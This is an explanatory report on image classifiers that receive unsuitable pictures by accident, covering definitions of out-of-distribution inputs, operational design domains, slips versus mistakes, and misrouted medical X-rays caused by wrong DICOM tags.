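# Accidental out-of-distribution inputs to image classifiers: wrong images and misunderstood scope

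## Why classifiers receive pictures they were not built for

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a list of species, diseases or architectural styles. Its developers train it on a large collection of labelled examples, but after its release other people choose the pictures. Some of these pictures fit no label on the list. Researchers call such a picture an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning roughly that it is unlike the pictures in the training data, or unlike those the developers meant the classifier to judge. Some people send these pictures to fool the system, but many come from people who picked the wrong file or think the classifier covers more than it does.

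*What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* (2018), by the engineer Pete Warden, describes a problem that the Plant Village team brought to him that year while developing a phone app to detect plant diseases. The app worked well on leaves, but when somebody pointed it at a computer keyboard, it reported a damaged crop. Warden remarked that this result shocks most people, though not computer vision researchers. He already knew of similar errors from Jetpac, a start-up that used to demonstrate AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest. Whenever the staff handed over a demo phone, people pointed it at their own faces and got labels such as "Oxygen mask" or "Seat belt", and a plate was labelled "Toilet seat".

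Warden traced these answers to the contest's list of 1,000 categories. It had no entry for a plate, and the nearest white, round thing on it was a toilet seat. He recalled that it had no entries for people either, although most of the training photographs of masks and seat belts had a face in them. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, count three categories of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but their figures otherwise support his explanation. They marked the faces in all 1.43 million images and found at least one face in 17% of them, and in 59% of those in the clothing categories. In 106 of the 1,000 categories, more than half the images contained a face. A network trained on such pictures may well treat a face as evidence for whatever people in the photographs tend to wear. The figures make it plausible that this happened on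 Jetpac's phones, but they do not prove it.

These examples are old and involve old networks, but the problem persists. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) shows examples from a monument-recognition app that has been in public use for more than four years. In them, the app marks architectural elements in users' pictures that contain none.

### The closed-world assumption

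All these cases stem from the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to some class on the list. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) state it in statistical terms in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Developers assume that the pictures a model receives in use come independently from the same distribution as its training pictures. Besides a complete list of classes, this requires that leaves in the field look like the leaves in the training set and turn up in similar proportions.

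Developers build image classifiers as if every picture belonged under one of the labels on a fixed list. Each training example carries one label from the list, and training rewards the network for giving that label a high score. The network then computes a score for every label, and the program reports the label with the highest. There is no label for "I don't know", and no training example teaches that response. The scores must add up to one, and some label always scores highest, often by a wide margin.

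The closed-world assumption, that every picture belongs to one of the listed classes, is a sensible simplification for a research contest because the organisers draw the test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, and each has a correct label on the list. It is no longer sensible once the public can use the model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. A trustworthy system would reject the selfies, but a closed-world classifier labels each one as a dish.

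Whether a picture is out of distribution depends on the classifier's list of labels. The ImageNet labels, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face reproduces in *imagenet 1k*, include "computer keyboard, keypad". The keyboard that somebody showed to Plant Village's crop disease model was out of distribution there, but it would have been an ordinary input to the network on Jetpac's phones.

Warden considered an obvious remedy, which is to add an "unknown" label. The developer would then have to choose which pictures to put under it, and in what proportion, from a practically unlimited number of possible photographs that show no diseased leaf. Pictures that closely resemble the known classes are a worse problem. If the developer labels an unlisted dog breed "unknown" and it looks nearly identical to a listed one, the model will also label as "unknown" many pictures of the listed breed that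 it would otherwise have identified correctly. Warden had more confidence in restricting the model to situations that match its training data, either through an interface that directs the user's camera or through a separate check for leaves before the crop model runs.

### What the model was trained on and what it is for

"Out of distribution" can refer to the training distribution or the intended distribution. The training distribution is the source from which the developers drew their examples, including incidental features such as season, place and camera. The intended distribution is the range of pictures the developers want the model to handle. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two with a classifier that has only two labels, sitting birds and flying birds. Its training photographs show birds sitting on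 trees and flying in the sky, but its developers also want it to recognise a sitting bird on snow or water. A photograph of a bird sitting on snow is therefore outside the training distribution but inside the intended one, and the correct label is "sitting bird". A photograph of a dog, or of a tree with no bird in it, is outside both.

Kaur and colleagues formalize this with two distributions, the training distribution D and the intended distribution D_I. D_I covers every image that can occur under D, as well as others that cannot. The intended inputs are the images x for which D_I(x) exceeds some small positive threshold ε. They propose to call an input out-of-distribution when the part of it that matters for the task (the bird, without the branch or the snow) has low probability under D_I. This definition doesn't depend on what the training set happened to contain, but applying it still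 does, because the developers have no sample of D_I and must estimate it from the training data.

A check that compares new pictures with the training data may refuse the bird on snow, even though the classifier should have judged it. This error is called a false rejection. The same check may accept a picture that shares only the background with the training data. Kaur and colleagues cite tests on a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, in which the out-of-distribution pictures showed water or land with no bird. Because the scenery was familiar, five established detection methods caught only between 23% and 42% of these pictures.

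Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a more general definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used set of benchmarks, after finding no mathematical definition in earlier work, including the founding papers. Their definition compares two distributions of image–label pairs, one of which is the reference. The other is out-of-distribution if, for any share δ below 100% and any positive number, however small, there is a region that holds more than δ of its probability and less than that number of the reference's. In other words, practically everything in it falls where the reference has nothing. Pictures of cars are out-of-distribution in this sense relative to a dataset of animals. The definition works for either notion because it takes the reference as given. Benchmarks use a published dataset as the reference, which is convenient but assumes that the training data and the purpose coincide, whereas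 anyone who releases a product has to decide what it is for.

### New content and new appearance

Pictures can differ from the training data in content or appearance. A dataset follows some joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y is its label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images P(X) changes, but the relationship between images and labels stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. The bird on snow is another example. In a semantic shift, P(Y) also changes, typically because new classes appear. The keyboard is a semantic shift for the crop app, and it also changes P(X) because keyboards do not look like leaves.

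After a covariate shift, the picture still has a correct label, and the model should give it. After a semantic shift, however, the model has "no hope of reaching a correct label" (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025), so the best it can do is decline to answer. Most research on OOD detection therefore targets only semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes one such method, treats pictures with only a covariate shift as in-distribution, and Zhang and colleagues still count a blurry photograph of a dog as a photograph of a dog.

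Kaur and colleagues count blurry or dark pictures that are difficult to label as outside the intended distribution, which seems to conflict with the blurry dog example. The disagreement is mostly one of degree, since some blur leaves the dog recognisable and some does not, and neither definition specifies when a picture stops having a usable label. P(Y) can also change without any new class appearing. Warden imagined using an animal classifier with penguins among its labels in the Amazon jungle. Its scores reflect how common penguins were in the training data, so it may still report penguins there, and every such report will presumably be a mistake. Correcting the scores for local frequencies helps with the penguins but not with the keyboard, because none of the labels is correct for a keyboard.

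Within semantic shift, researchers distinguish near OOD from far OOD, but they define the terms inconsistently. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) distinguishes them by how similar in meaning the new picture is to the known classes. *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, defines near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the training data only in content, and far-OOD datasets as those that also look obviously different. *COOkeD* follows *OpenOOD*'s usage.

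On small datasets the two criteria tend to agree. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. Zhang and colleagues pair it with photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near OOD, and with handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far OOD. This scheme doesn't work for ImageNet, because little is clearly remote in meaning from all 1,000 of its varied categories. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the OOD test sets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them, calling the hard ones near and the easy ones far. This is practical, but near OOD is then harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the sets were labeled. Under any of these definitions, the terms describe how a picture relates to a dataset and don't indicate why somebody sent it.

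### A term from driving automation

The intended distribution is a statistical idea, and users do not read statistics. Engineers of automated vehicles have a term for the same kind of boundary in words. SAE International, the professional body for automotive engineering, first issued its standard vocabulary of driving automation, J3016, in January 2014. That edition spoke of "driving modes", such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), preferred "operational design domain" for many of these uses, and the current edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), advises against the older term because it leaves out many of the relevant conditions. (The usual abbreviation of the new term, ODD, is unfortunately one letter away from OOD.)

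The standard's 2021 wording defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road and traffic features. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The conditions make up a single domain, and the system works as designed only when all of them hold, so this vehicle would be outside its domain on the base at midnight.

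Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to show how the operational design domain relates to the training data. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain, even though the model may never have learned it. The detector may misread both signs, but the developers owe their customers a fix only for the European one. Hodge and colleagues note that owners also deliberately take systems outside their domain, for example by importing a car designed for American roads into Britain.

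A crop-disease classifier has a domain: certain crops and diseases, probably leaves at close range, perhaps one region and one kind of camera. The label list covers only the crops and diseases, and developers seldom write down the rest. They could not write it down completely even if they tried. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the domain as people describe it, in terms of weather, roads and traffic, from the distribution of pixels that reaches the network. The possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so no specification can list them. The paper is about perception in vehicles and expressly excludes classifiers that give one label per image, but this argument does not depend on anything specific to driving.

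A vehicle can test several of its operating conditions without interpreting a scene, by checking the time on a clock, its position on a map and its speed on an instrument. It cannot test all of them this way, and Hodge and colleagues warn that in complex environments it is hard to tell when a system has left its domain. For a classifier, the condition that matters most is what the picture shows, and the only evidence of that is the picture itself. No sensor can detect whether the picture shows a leaf of a crop on the classifier's list, so a program has to recognise the content of the image, including content that its developers never thought of.

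Users may also submit unsuitable pictures because they misunderstand what a classifier covers. SAE International expects manufacturers of automated driving features to tell prospective users the limits, for instance in an owner's manual. The user of a free recognition app is more likely to get only a name, a camera button and an answer, and if the app answers every picture, its answers give no hint of its limits. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues use a term from automated driving for the misunderstanding that can follow. Their monument app covers four architectural styles: Hispano-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. A visitor who photographs a monument in another style has made a reasonable guess about what the app is for, but often gets a confident, plausible but wrong label.

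## What makes an input accidental

Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues sort the out-of-distribution images that a classifier may receive into four categories, one of which is accidental inputs. This category includes both images selected by mistake and images sent by users who misunderstand the classifier's scope. For example, a user who sends a monument app a photograph of lunch has probably selected the wrong one, while a user who sends a photograph of an office block has probably misjudged what the app covers.

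Accidental inputs reach the model through a sender's error, unlike malicious inputs, which someone crafts to deceive it. Degraded images may show a suitable subject but have heavy noise, extreme lighting, motion blur or compression. Novel classes belong to the task but were absent from training, such as an unfamiliar breed in a classifier of common dog breeds.

Accidental inputs come in two kinds. A dissimilar-context input, like the lunch, has nothing to do with the task. A similar-context input, like the office block, is related to the task but lies outside what the model covers. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the first kind to an accident during submission and suggest that the second may result from "a partial misunderstanding of the operational design domain".

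### The nested worlds

Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues also arrange pictures by how close they are to the task, using nested sets that they call worlds. The innermost is the known world K, which holds the classes in the training data. The full problem world F surrounds it and holds every class that belongs to the task, learned or not. One or more superclasses S₁ to Sₙ surround F, each broader than the one inside it. The near-world N surrounds these and holds all pictures of the same general type as the task's own. The full ordering is K ⊂ F ⊂ Sₙ ⊂ … ⊂ S₁ ⊂ N, and everything outside N belongs to the far-world.

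Their main example is a classifier of dog breeds, with a series of yes-or-no questions to sort any picture. The first question is whether the picture is an ordinary colour photograph of the real world. A medical scan is not, so it belongs to the far-world. The next is whether the picture shows an animal. A photograph of a keyboard does not, so it belongs to the near-world. Later questions exclude a lizard because it is not a mammal, a cat because it is not a canine, and a wolf because it is not a dog. The last question is whether the dog belongs to one of the breeds, perhaps 50 of them, that the model has learned. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues built a system on this plan, using a separate filter to answer each question.

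| World | Dog-breed example | OOD inputs that Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|
| Far-world | Medical images, handwritten characters, textures | Accidental mistakes (medium), attacks (low) |
| Near-world | Photographs of people, vehicles or buildings | Accidental mistakes (medium), attacks (high) |
| Superclasses | Animals, then mammals, then canines | Misunderstandings, increasing towards the centre; attacks, decreasing |
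| Full problem world | Dogs of any breed | Novel classes (high) |
| Known world | Dogs of the breeds in the training data | None |

The kind of user error to expect changes where the superclasses begin. Someone who submits a picture of a wolf may well think that the classifier handles wolves, but hardly anyone would think it handles keyboards. The near-world is near only in appearance. Its contents are as irrelevant to dog breeds as those of the far-world, and dissimilar-context inputs occur in both. For a handwritten-digit classifier, even an ordinary photograph belongs to the far-world.

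The ratings in the table are expectations that aren't based on counts. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues use the same plus signs for how common an input is and for how much harm it does, so a developer cannot use the table to predict how many wrong pictures of each kind a classifier will receive. The table also has no row for degraded images. A badly blurred photograph of a listed breed belongs to the known world by its content, but Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues expect no out-of-distribution inputs in that world.

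### Sender and image

One picture can fall into several of the four categories because they rest on two different criteria. "Malicious" and "accidental" describe the sender, while "degraded" and "novel" describe the image. Suppose a user believes a dog app covers every breed and sends it a shaky photograph of a breed it was not trained on. The photograph is degraded, it shows a novel class, and the user has misunderstood the app's operational design domain.

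This overlap is hard to see in the worlds because each region is shown with its typical kind of input. In the monument version, an office block lies among the superclasses, where misunderstandings are supposed to occur, and a Romanesque church lies in the full problem world as a novel class. The people who sent these pictures may have made exactly the same mistake about the app. The difference still matters to the developers. They could collect photographs of Romanesque churches and train the model to recognise the style, as Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues propose for novel classes, but retraining on office blocks would make little sense for a monument app.

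Other researchers avoid the overlap by not considering who sent the input. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark called BROAD, which covers five kinds of shift away from ImageNet: novel classes, adversarial perturbations (small changes computed to make a model fail), synthetic images, corruptions and multiple labels. The corruptions are blur, noise, snow and brightness, each at the highest of five strengths. The multiple-label set contains 2,000 photographs in which at least two listed classes take up much of the frame, so no single label is right. The paper gives the example of a system that looks for dangerous objects and labels a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat".

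Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, also list five threats: novel classes, adversarial inputs, distributional shifts such as a change in contrast, noise, and anomalies, meaning sensor failures so severe that the image no longer shows anything, as when it comes out black. Under both schemes, a keyboard sent to a crop-disease classifier would count as a novel class, and so would a leaf disease that the developers left out. Neither scheme distinguishes between uploading the wrong file and reasonably assuming that the classifier covers the image. This is hardly a defect for Ferreira and colleagues, who are concerned with machines such as autonomous vehicles, whose cameras supply the pictures without anybody choosing which ones to submit. In an app with an upload button, the user's choice of image is an additional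 source of error.

Even a list of image types can depend on the sender's intent if it uses the word "adversarial", because some definitions of that word refer to intent. Ferreira and colleagues define an adversarial input as one whose small modifications, whoever made them, cause the model to fail with high confidence. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, define a physical adversarial example as an input that a malicious entity sends with the sole aim of misleading the system. Their catalogue, a joint work of Microsoft and Harvard, sorts failures by intent into eleven attacks and six unintended failures. The unintended failures include "natural adversarial examples", on which a system fails although no attacker has altered anything. None of the six specifically describes a user sending the wrong picture, and the closest is distributional shift,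 which covers any system used in conditions unlike those it was tested in.

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) classifies out-of-distribution medical images by the mistakes and biases that can enter at different stages of data acquisition, rather than by intent or appearance alone. Its three groups are images unrelated to the task, images prepared incorrectly, and images of a type missing from the training data because of selection bias. For a model that reads frontal chest X-rays, a wrist X-ray is unrelated, a side view of the chest is incorrectly prepared, and a chest with a disease absent from training belongs to the third group. The scheme shows who made the error. A technician may have sent the wrist or side view by mistake, but a doctor who submits a properly taken X-ray of an unlisted disease has done nothing wrong, since it was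 the developers who left the disease out of the training data.

### One photograph and four senders

Suppose four people send the same photograph of a keyboard to a crop-disease classifier. The first meant to send a leaf, the second is curious about what the app will answer, the third wants a silly diagnosis to share with friends, and the fourth wants to fill the operator's records with false reports of disease. The four files are identical, so the classifier computes the same scores for each, and any filter that looks only at the picture must accept all four or refuse all four. How the file was submitted may not identify the attacker either. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that somebody who alters an image to fool a model needs no special privileges and submits it just as a legitimate user would.

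If an accidental input is one that the sender submits without intending to deceive or test the model, then only the case of the misplaced leaf qualifies. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* applies the British Health and Safety Executive's scheme to industrial accidents in South Korea. The scheme divides human failure into unintentional errors and violations, in which somebody intentionally does something wrong. The attack is clearly a violation and the prank arguably is. Pointing a phone at a keyboard out of curiosity fits neither category, because it is deliberate but not wrong.

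Some developers invite pictures of things outside their classifier's classes. Fetch!, a dog-breed app that Microsoft released in 2016, accepts pictures of people and tells them which breed they resemble, so a selfie is an intended input. For an inanimate object, it may answer "No dogs found!" and guess what the object is. The keyboard that made the Plant Village app famous may also have been submitted out of curiosity, since a keyboard is an easy thing to try when testing the app at a desk without a plant.

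A looser definition could count any input sent without malice as accidental. This would group the curious sender with the person who lost the leaf, although only the latter has an error to correct.

### What the category is good for

No program can tell from the picture alone whether an input is accidental, but the category is useful because it lets a developer make assumptions about the people who send such pictures.

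People who send an unsuitable picture by accident are not searching for a model's weak points. Let A be the set of unsuitable pictures that a filter fails to stop, and let Q be the distribution of pictures that people send by accident. An accidental picture gets past the filter with probability Q(A). If the filter misses 5% of accidental pictures, Q(A) is 0.05, and it stays there as long as people keep making the same errors in the same proportions. An attacker who has found one picture in A can send it repeatedly and get through every time. A representative sample of past accidents is therefore enough to estimate how well a filter will stop future accidents, but it is of very little use for estimating how well the filter will stop an attack.

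Computer security researchers have long distinguished accidental errors from those an opponent causes deliberately. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, discusses cryptographic protocols, which computers use to identify users and which may consist of as few as two messages. Even protocols this short are hard to get right, and people have found errors in well-known ones years after their publication. This is because a hostile opponent can change the messages at will, so that the answers are wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Someone who uploads the wrong file by accident does not time the mistake to cause harm.

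Accidents also occur at some natural rate, which developers can change. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, observes that attackers have incentives, whereas operators' errors are related to their training, their competence and the user interface. Suppose that an app receives 10,000 pictures, 2% of them accidental, and that its filter misses 5% of the accidental ones. About ten accidental pictures will then reach the classifier (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05). A clearer upload screen that halves the rate of accidents would reduce this to about five, as would a filter that misses half as many, but the clearer screen would not help against a determined attacker.

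A change in the rate of wrong uploads may be visible across many pictures even when no single picture looks suspicious. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, say that a classifier operates "out-of-specs" whenever the distribution of its inputs in use differs from the one in training. They list causes ranging from user errors to deliberate sabotage, and the definition applies regardless of the cause. They test batches of pictures instead of single ones, which could reveal a jump in wrong uploads after a change to the interface, though an operator would still have to find out why the jump occurred.

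People who send a picture by accident usually want to correct it. If the app reports that no leaf was detected, they can send a picture of the leaf. An attacker can use the same message to learn which test the next picture has to pass. What the sender does next may also reveal more about them than the first picture did. For example, a picture of a leaf sent ten seconds after one of a keyboard suggests that the keyboard was the wrong file.

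### Slips and mistakes

Research on human error has a pair of terms that fits the two kinds of accident well. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Norman (1981), who examined roughly 1,000 slips, defines a slip as doing something other than what one intended. He gives the example of driving to the fish store by a route that is almost the same as the route home. A distracted driver misses the turn and arrives home without any fish. The plan was sound, but the driver did not carry it out. Norman does not count errors in choosing goals or making decisions as slips.

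Another psychologist, James Reason, calls these other errors mistakes. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of the book *The Human Contribution*, he separates the types by asking whether the person intended to act and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or, where memory failed, a lapse. If they went as planned but missed their goal, the plan was inadequate and the error is a mistake. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and one who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake.

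With image classifiers, a slip typically produces a dissimilar-context input and a mistake a similar-context input. This pairing is new to this report, since neither psychologist was writing about image classifiers, and Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues describe the two causes without these terms. A user who means to send a picture of a leaf but taps the one beside it has a good plan and carries it out badly. A user who sends a photo of an office block to a monument app does what they planned, but the plan rests on a false belief about the app. Reason would probably call this a rule-based mistake, in which somebody applies a normally good rule without noticing that it does not hold in the case at hand. Here the rule is "this app identifies buildings", which works well enough for a cathedral but not for an office block.

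Distinguishing the two errors is useful because they need different remedies. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, makes the same point about health care, where failures of execution and failures of planning call for different kinds of risk management. An app could show the selected picture and ask the user to confirm it. Norman notes that people catch many slips as they make them, and a preview gives them another chance to do so. It doesn't help the user with the office block, who will confirm the picture because it shows the building they meant to select. That user needs to learn which styles the app covers, which someone who tapped the wrong thumbnail already knows.

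The match is not exact, however. A tourist who means to send the monument app a photograph of a cathedral may tap one of a hotel instead, which is a slip with a related picture. Someone who thinks the app recognises any object may send it a picture of a keyboard, which is a mistake with an unrelated picture. Norman's scheme also has a borderline case, the mode error, in which a person misjudges the state of a system and does what would have been right in another state. If an app has separate settings for plants and birds, a user who photographs a bird in the plant setting has made a slip by Norman's classification, even though the user believed the app was set for birds.

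It is safer to define the two kinds of accidental input by whether the picture is related to the task, because a person or a program can check that from the picture alone. Whether the sender made a slip or a mistake has to be inferred, and a developer may need to see the sender's next upload or ask the sender to find out.

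## Unrelated images sent by mistake

A dissimilar-context input shows a subject unrelated to the classifier's task, though it may look similar to the images the classifier is meant for. A knee X-ray and a chest X-ray both show grey shapes on a dark background, and both may come from the same machine in the same file format. But the knee X-ray is unrelated to the task of a model that detects lung disease, because none of the findings the model is designed to detect can occur in a knee. Under Cao and colleagues' scheme, a side view of the chest is instead an incorrectly prepared image.

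The definition covers images sent by software as well as by people. A person may choose the wrong file, press the shutter too early or point the camera at the wrong thing, and software can send an image to the wrong model.

### Errors with a phone

The monument app that Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues studied accepts both new photographs and uploads, and users can make different mistakes with each. When uploading, they may select the wrong image. For example, a gardener who wants to send a photograph of a leaf to a crop-disease app may tap a picture of a receipt instead. The wrong image could be any picture on the phone, including screenshots, documents and photographs of relatives.

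The range of mistaken images is narrower with a live camera. If the gardener's thumb touches the shutter button while they are still raising the phone, the picture will probably show something unrelated, such as soil or a shoe. If the same slip happens half a second later, the picture might show part of the leaf, blurred, which would make it a degraded image of the right subject.

A user can also send an unrelated image by framing a photograph badly. A gardener photographing a small leaf may not notice that a wall fills most of the frame. Many classifiers crop a photograph to its central square and shrink it before computing any scores, so a leaf near the edge may disappear and leave only the wall.

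### How a scan reaches the wrong model

In a hospital, software may pass a scan to a diagnostic model before anyone has checked that the model is meant for that kind of scan. Hospitals store scans as DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) files, each containing an image and a header of labelled fields, or tags, such as the name of the scanner, a description of the study and the body part examined. A routing program compares the tags with a set of rules and forwards the file to the matching model.

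*Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) lists the rules used at the University of California, San Francisco to send scans to a hip-fracture model. A scan is sent if its tags identify it as an X-ray, give "PELVIS" as the study description and name one of a few pilot scanners. The Mayo Clinic routes scans by their tags on a much larger scale. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinic's radiologists use 17 algorithms developed in-house, which together average more than 10,000 runs a week. Hospitals can let people choose the scans instead, but *Implementing Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Radiology Workflow* warns that users may pick the wrong series of images, much the same error as tapping the wrong thumbnail.

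Suppose a hospital's router sends every X-ray tagged "CHEST" to a chest model. After X-raying a patient's chest, the technologist operating the scanner X-rays another patient's sore knee but leaves the chest protocol (a stored group of settings for one kind of examination) selected. The machine copies "CHEST" from the protocol into the knee image's header, so the router sends the image to the chest model. The model resizes the image and computes a score for each of its findings, such as fluid around the lungs. If any score exceeds its threshold, the archive receives a report of lung disease attached to the knee image.

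The same tag also keeps the image from reaching the hospital's knee-fracture model, whose rule requires the tag "KNEE". This error is easier to overlook, because a radiologist may not notice that a result is missing. Cook and colleagues describe a larger failure of this sort. After somebody changed the description of a series of MRI scans, the router no longer recognised them, and runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres fell to zero. The team noticed because it received weekly run counts by email, but a single missing image would hardly have changed the count.

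The best-known figure for wrong tags is 15.3%, which *Practical applications of deep learning* (Dratsch, Korenkov and colleagues, 2020) cites as evidence that such tags are unreliable. It comes from *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization* (Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues, 2002), which examined headers from two CT and two MRI scanners at Aachen University Hospital. Only one of the four machines filled in the "Body Part Examined" tag. Over four months, 90 of 580 images (15.5%) had a wrong entry, and a one-month check a year later found wrong entries in 15.3% of 562 images. The main cause was that staff often used a protocol from another kind of examination on purpose, because it gave a better image, and left its tag unchanged.

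A figure from one scanner more than twenty years ago is weak evidence about X-rays today, but newer studies have also found many errors. For *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists reviewed the body-part labels at two hospitals and changed 3.9% of 297,846 labels at one and 12.8% of 91,490 at the other. Tags for the direction of the X-ray beam have similar problems. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, the series description gave a direction for only 56.5% of 22,274 chest X-rays, and in 2.9% of those it would have mislabeled a side view as a frontal one.

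Most X-rays tagged with the wrong body part probably do not go to a model for a distant part of the body, such as a knee image to a chest model. Langer, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Radiograph Anatomical Region Classification*, trained a network to recognise 14 body regions in X-rays from a Munich hospital. Its prediction differed from the archive's label on 328 of 9,746 test images. A radiologist reviewed those 328 and found that 116 were labelled with the wrong region and another 36 showed none of the 14. At least 1.2% of the labels were therefore for the wrong region, and the true share may be higher because the radiologist did not review the images on which network and label agreed. But the errors were mostly between neighbouring regions, such as hand and wrist, shoulder and collarbone, or adjoining parts of the spine, and a model for one region may be able to handle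 images of its neighbour.

A trial in Moscow comes closer to measuring which images reach a model. In *AI-Based CXR First Reading*, Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues (2023) used a commercial system to analyse 5,373 chest X-ray studies that were routed to it automatically, and later excluded 621 (11.6%). These included side views, rotated patients and other parts of the body, so 11.6% is an upper limit on the share of unrelated images. The system relied on tags to select its input, and Vasilev and colleagues recommend that such systems also check the image.

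Some products already reject unsuitable scans. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, tested a commercial tool for chest and limb X-rays on 300 X-rays from mock examinations. The tool should have rejected the 42 that showed parts such as the skull, spine and abdomen. It rejected 41, but reported a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in the other, a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen.

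### Checking the image instead of the tag

In their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies say that tags are often insufficient for routing because study names vary and change and headers may be incomplete. They suggest using a model to identify what each image shows and routing the image accordingly. A router can also combine the two methods. The router in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* runs a fatty liver algorithm only after checking both the procedure code and the images to confirm that the patient received no contrast dye.

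Mitsuyama and colleagues built two networks that could serve as such a check. Both use EfficientNet, a standard design for image recognition, pretrained on ImageNet. The first, Xp-Bodypart-Checker, assigns an X-ray to one of seven categories: head, neck, chest, incomplete chest (the picture cuts off part of the lungs), abdomen, pelvis or extremities. They trained it on 237,475 X-rays from one hospital. It correctly classified 98.5% of the 91,490 X-rays from the other hospital and 98.6% of 40,005 arm and hand X-rays from a public collection.

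The second network, CXp-Projection-Rotation-Checker, handles only chest X-rays. It determines whether the beam passed from front to back, from back to front or sideways, and whether the image is upright, upside down or turned to the left or right. Mitsuyama and colleagues trained it on public collections from the United States and Spain and tested it on 87,510 X-rays from a hospital that had contributed to neither collection. It identified the beam direction correctly in 98.5% of the X-rays and the rotation in more than 99.9%. The rotation test was rather artificial because the researchers had turned the images themselves, in equal numbers each way.

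The body-part network would very probably recognise that the knee is not a chest. Mitsuyama and colleagues show one example of an error, a chest X-ray that the network classified as an abdomen, and attribute it to the overlap between the two regions. A knee looks much less like a chest than an abdomen does. The paper proposes that the archive warn a person whenever the network's prediction differs from the tag. At the second hospital, where 12.8% of the labels needed correction and the network erred on 1.5% of images, most warnings would be justified. With more accurate tags, most warnings could be false. If 100 of 10,000 tags were wrong and the network kept its 1.5% error rate, it would flag nearly all of the 100, but also about 150 images whose tags were correct.

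A network that checks for unsuitable images may itself receive images it was not built for. Dratsch and colleagues trained theirs on the 30 most common kinds of X-ray at University Hospital Cologne, which made up 81.7% of the 71,274 X-rays taken there in 2017. The other 13,055, about 36 a day, belonged to 72 rarer kinds for which the network has no label. Dratsch and colleagues suggest forwarding an image automatically only if the network's score exceeds 90% and it classifies that kind reliably. Images of a less reliable kind with a score below 70% would go to a person. The network's average score was 95.2% for correct answers and 68.2% for wrong ones, which supports the idea. However, every image in that comparison belonged to one of the 30 kinds, so we can't tell from it how the network would score other kinds. Mitsuyama and colleagues used seven broad categories, which leave fewer images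 without a label, though their study excluded full-body scans and, at the two hospitals, children.

### The wrong patient's chest X-ray

None of these checks would detect a chest X-ray filed under the wrong name. Suppose a technologist X-rays one patient while another's record is open. The tag "CHEST" matches the image, and the chest model was trained on many thousands of similar X-rays. The model may classify the image correctly, and a doctor may then treat the wrong person for pneumonia. Although this is the wrong image, it is not out of distribution, so it cannot be a dissimilar-context input.

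An OOD detector computes its score from the image alone. If the hospital attaches two patients' chest X-rays to each other's records, the images and their scores stay the same, so no threshold on the score can identify the swapped images. The gardener could make the same kind of error by uploading last week's photograph of a different tomato plant.

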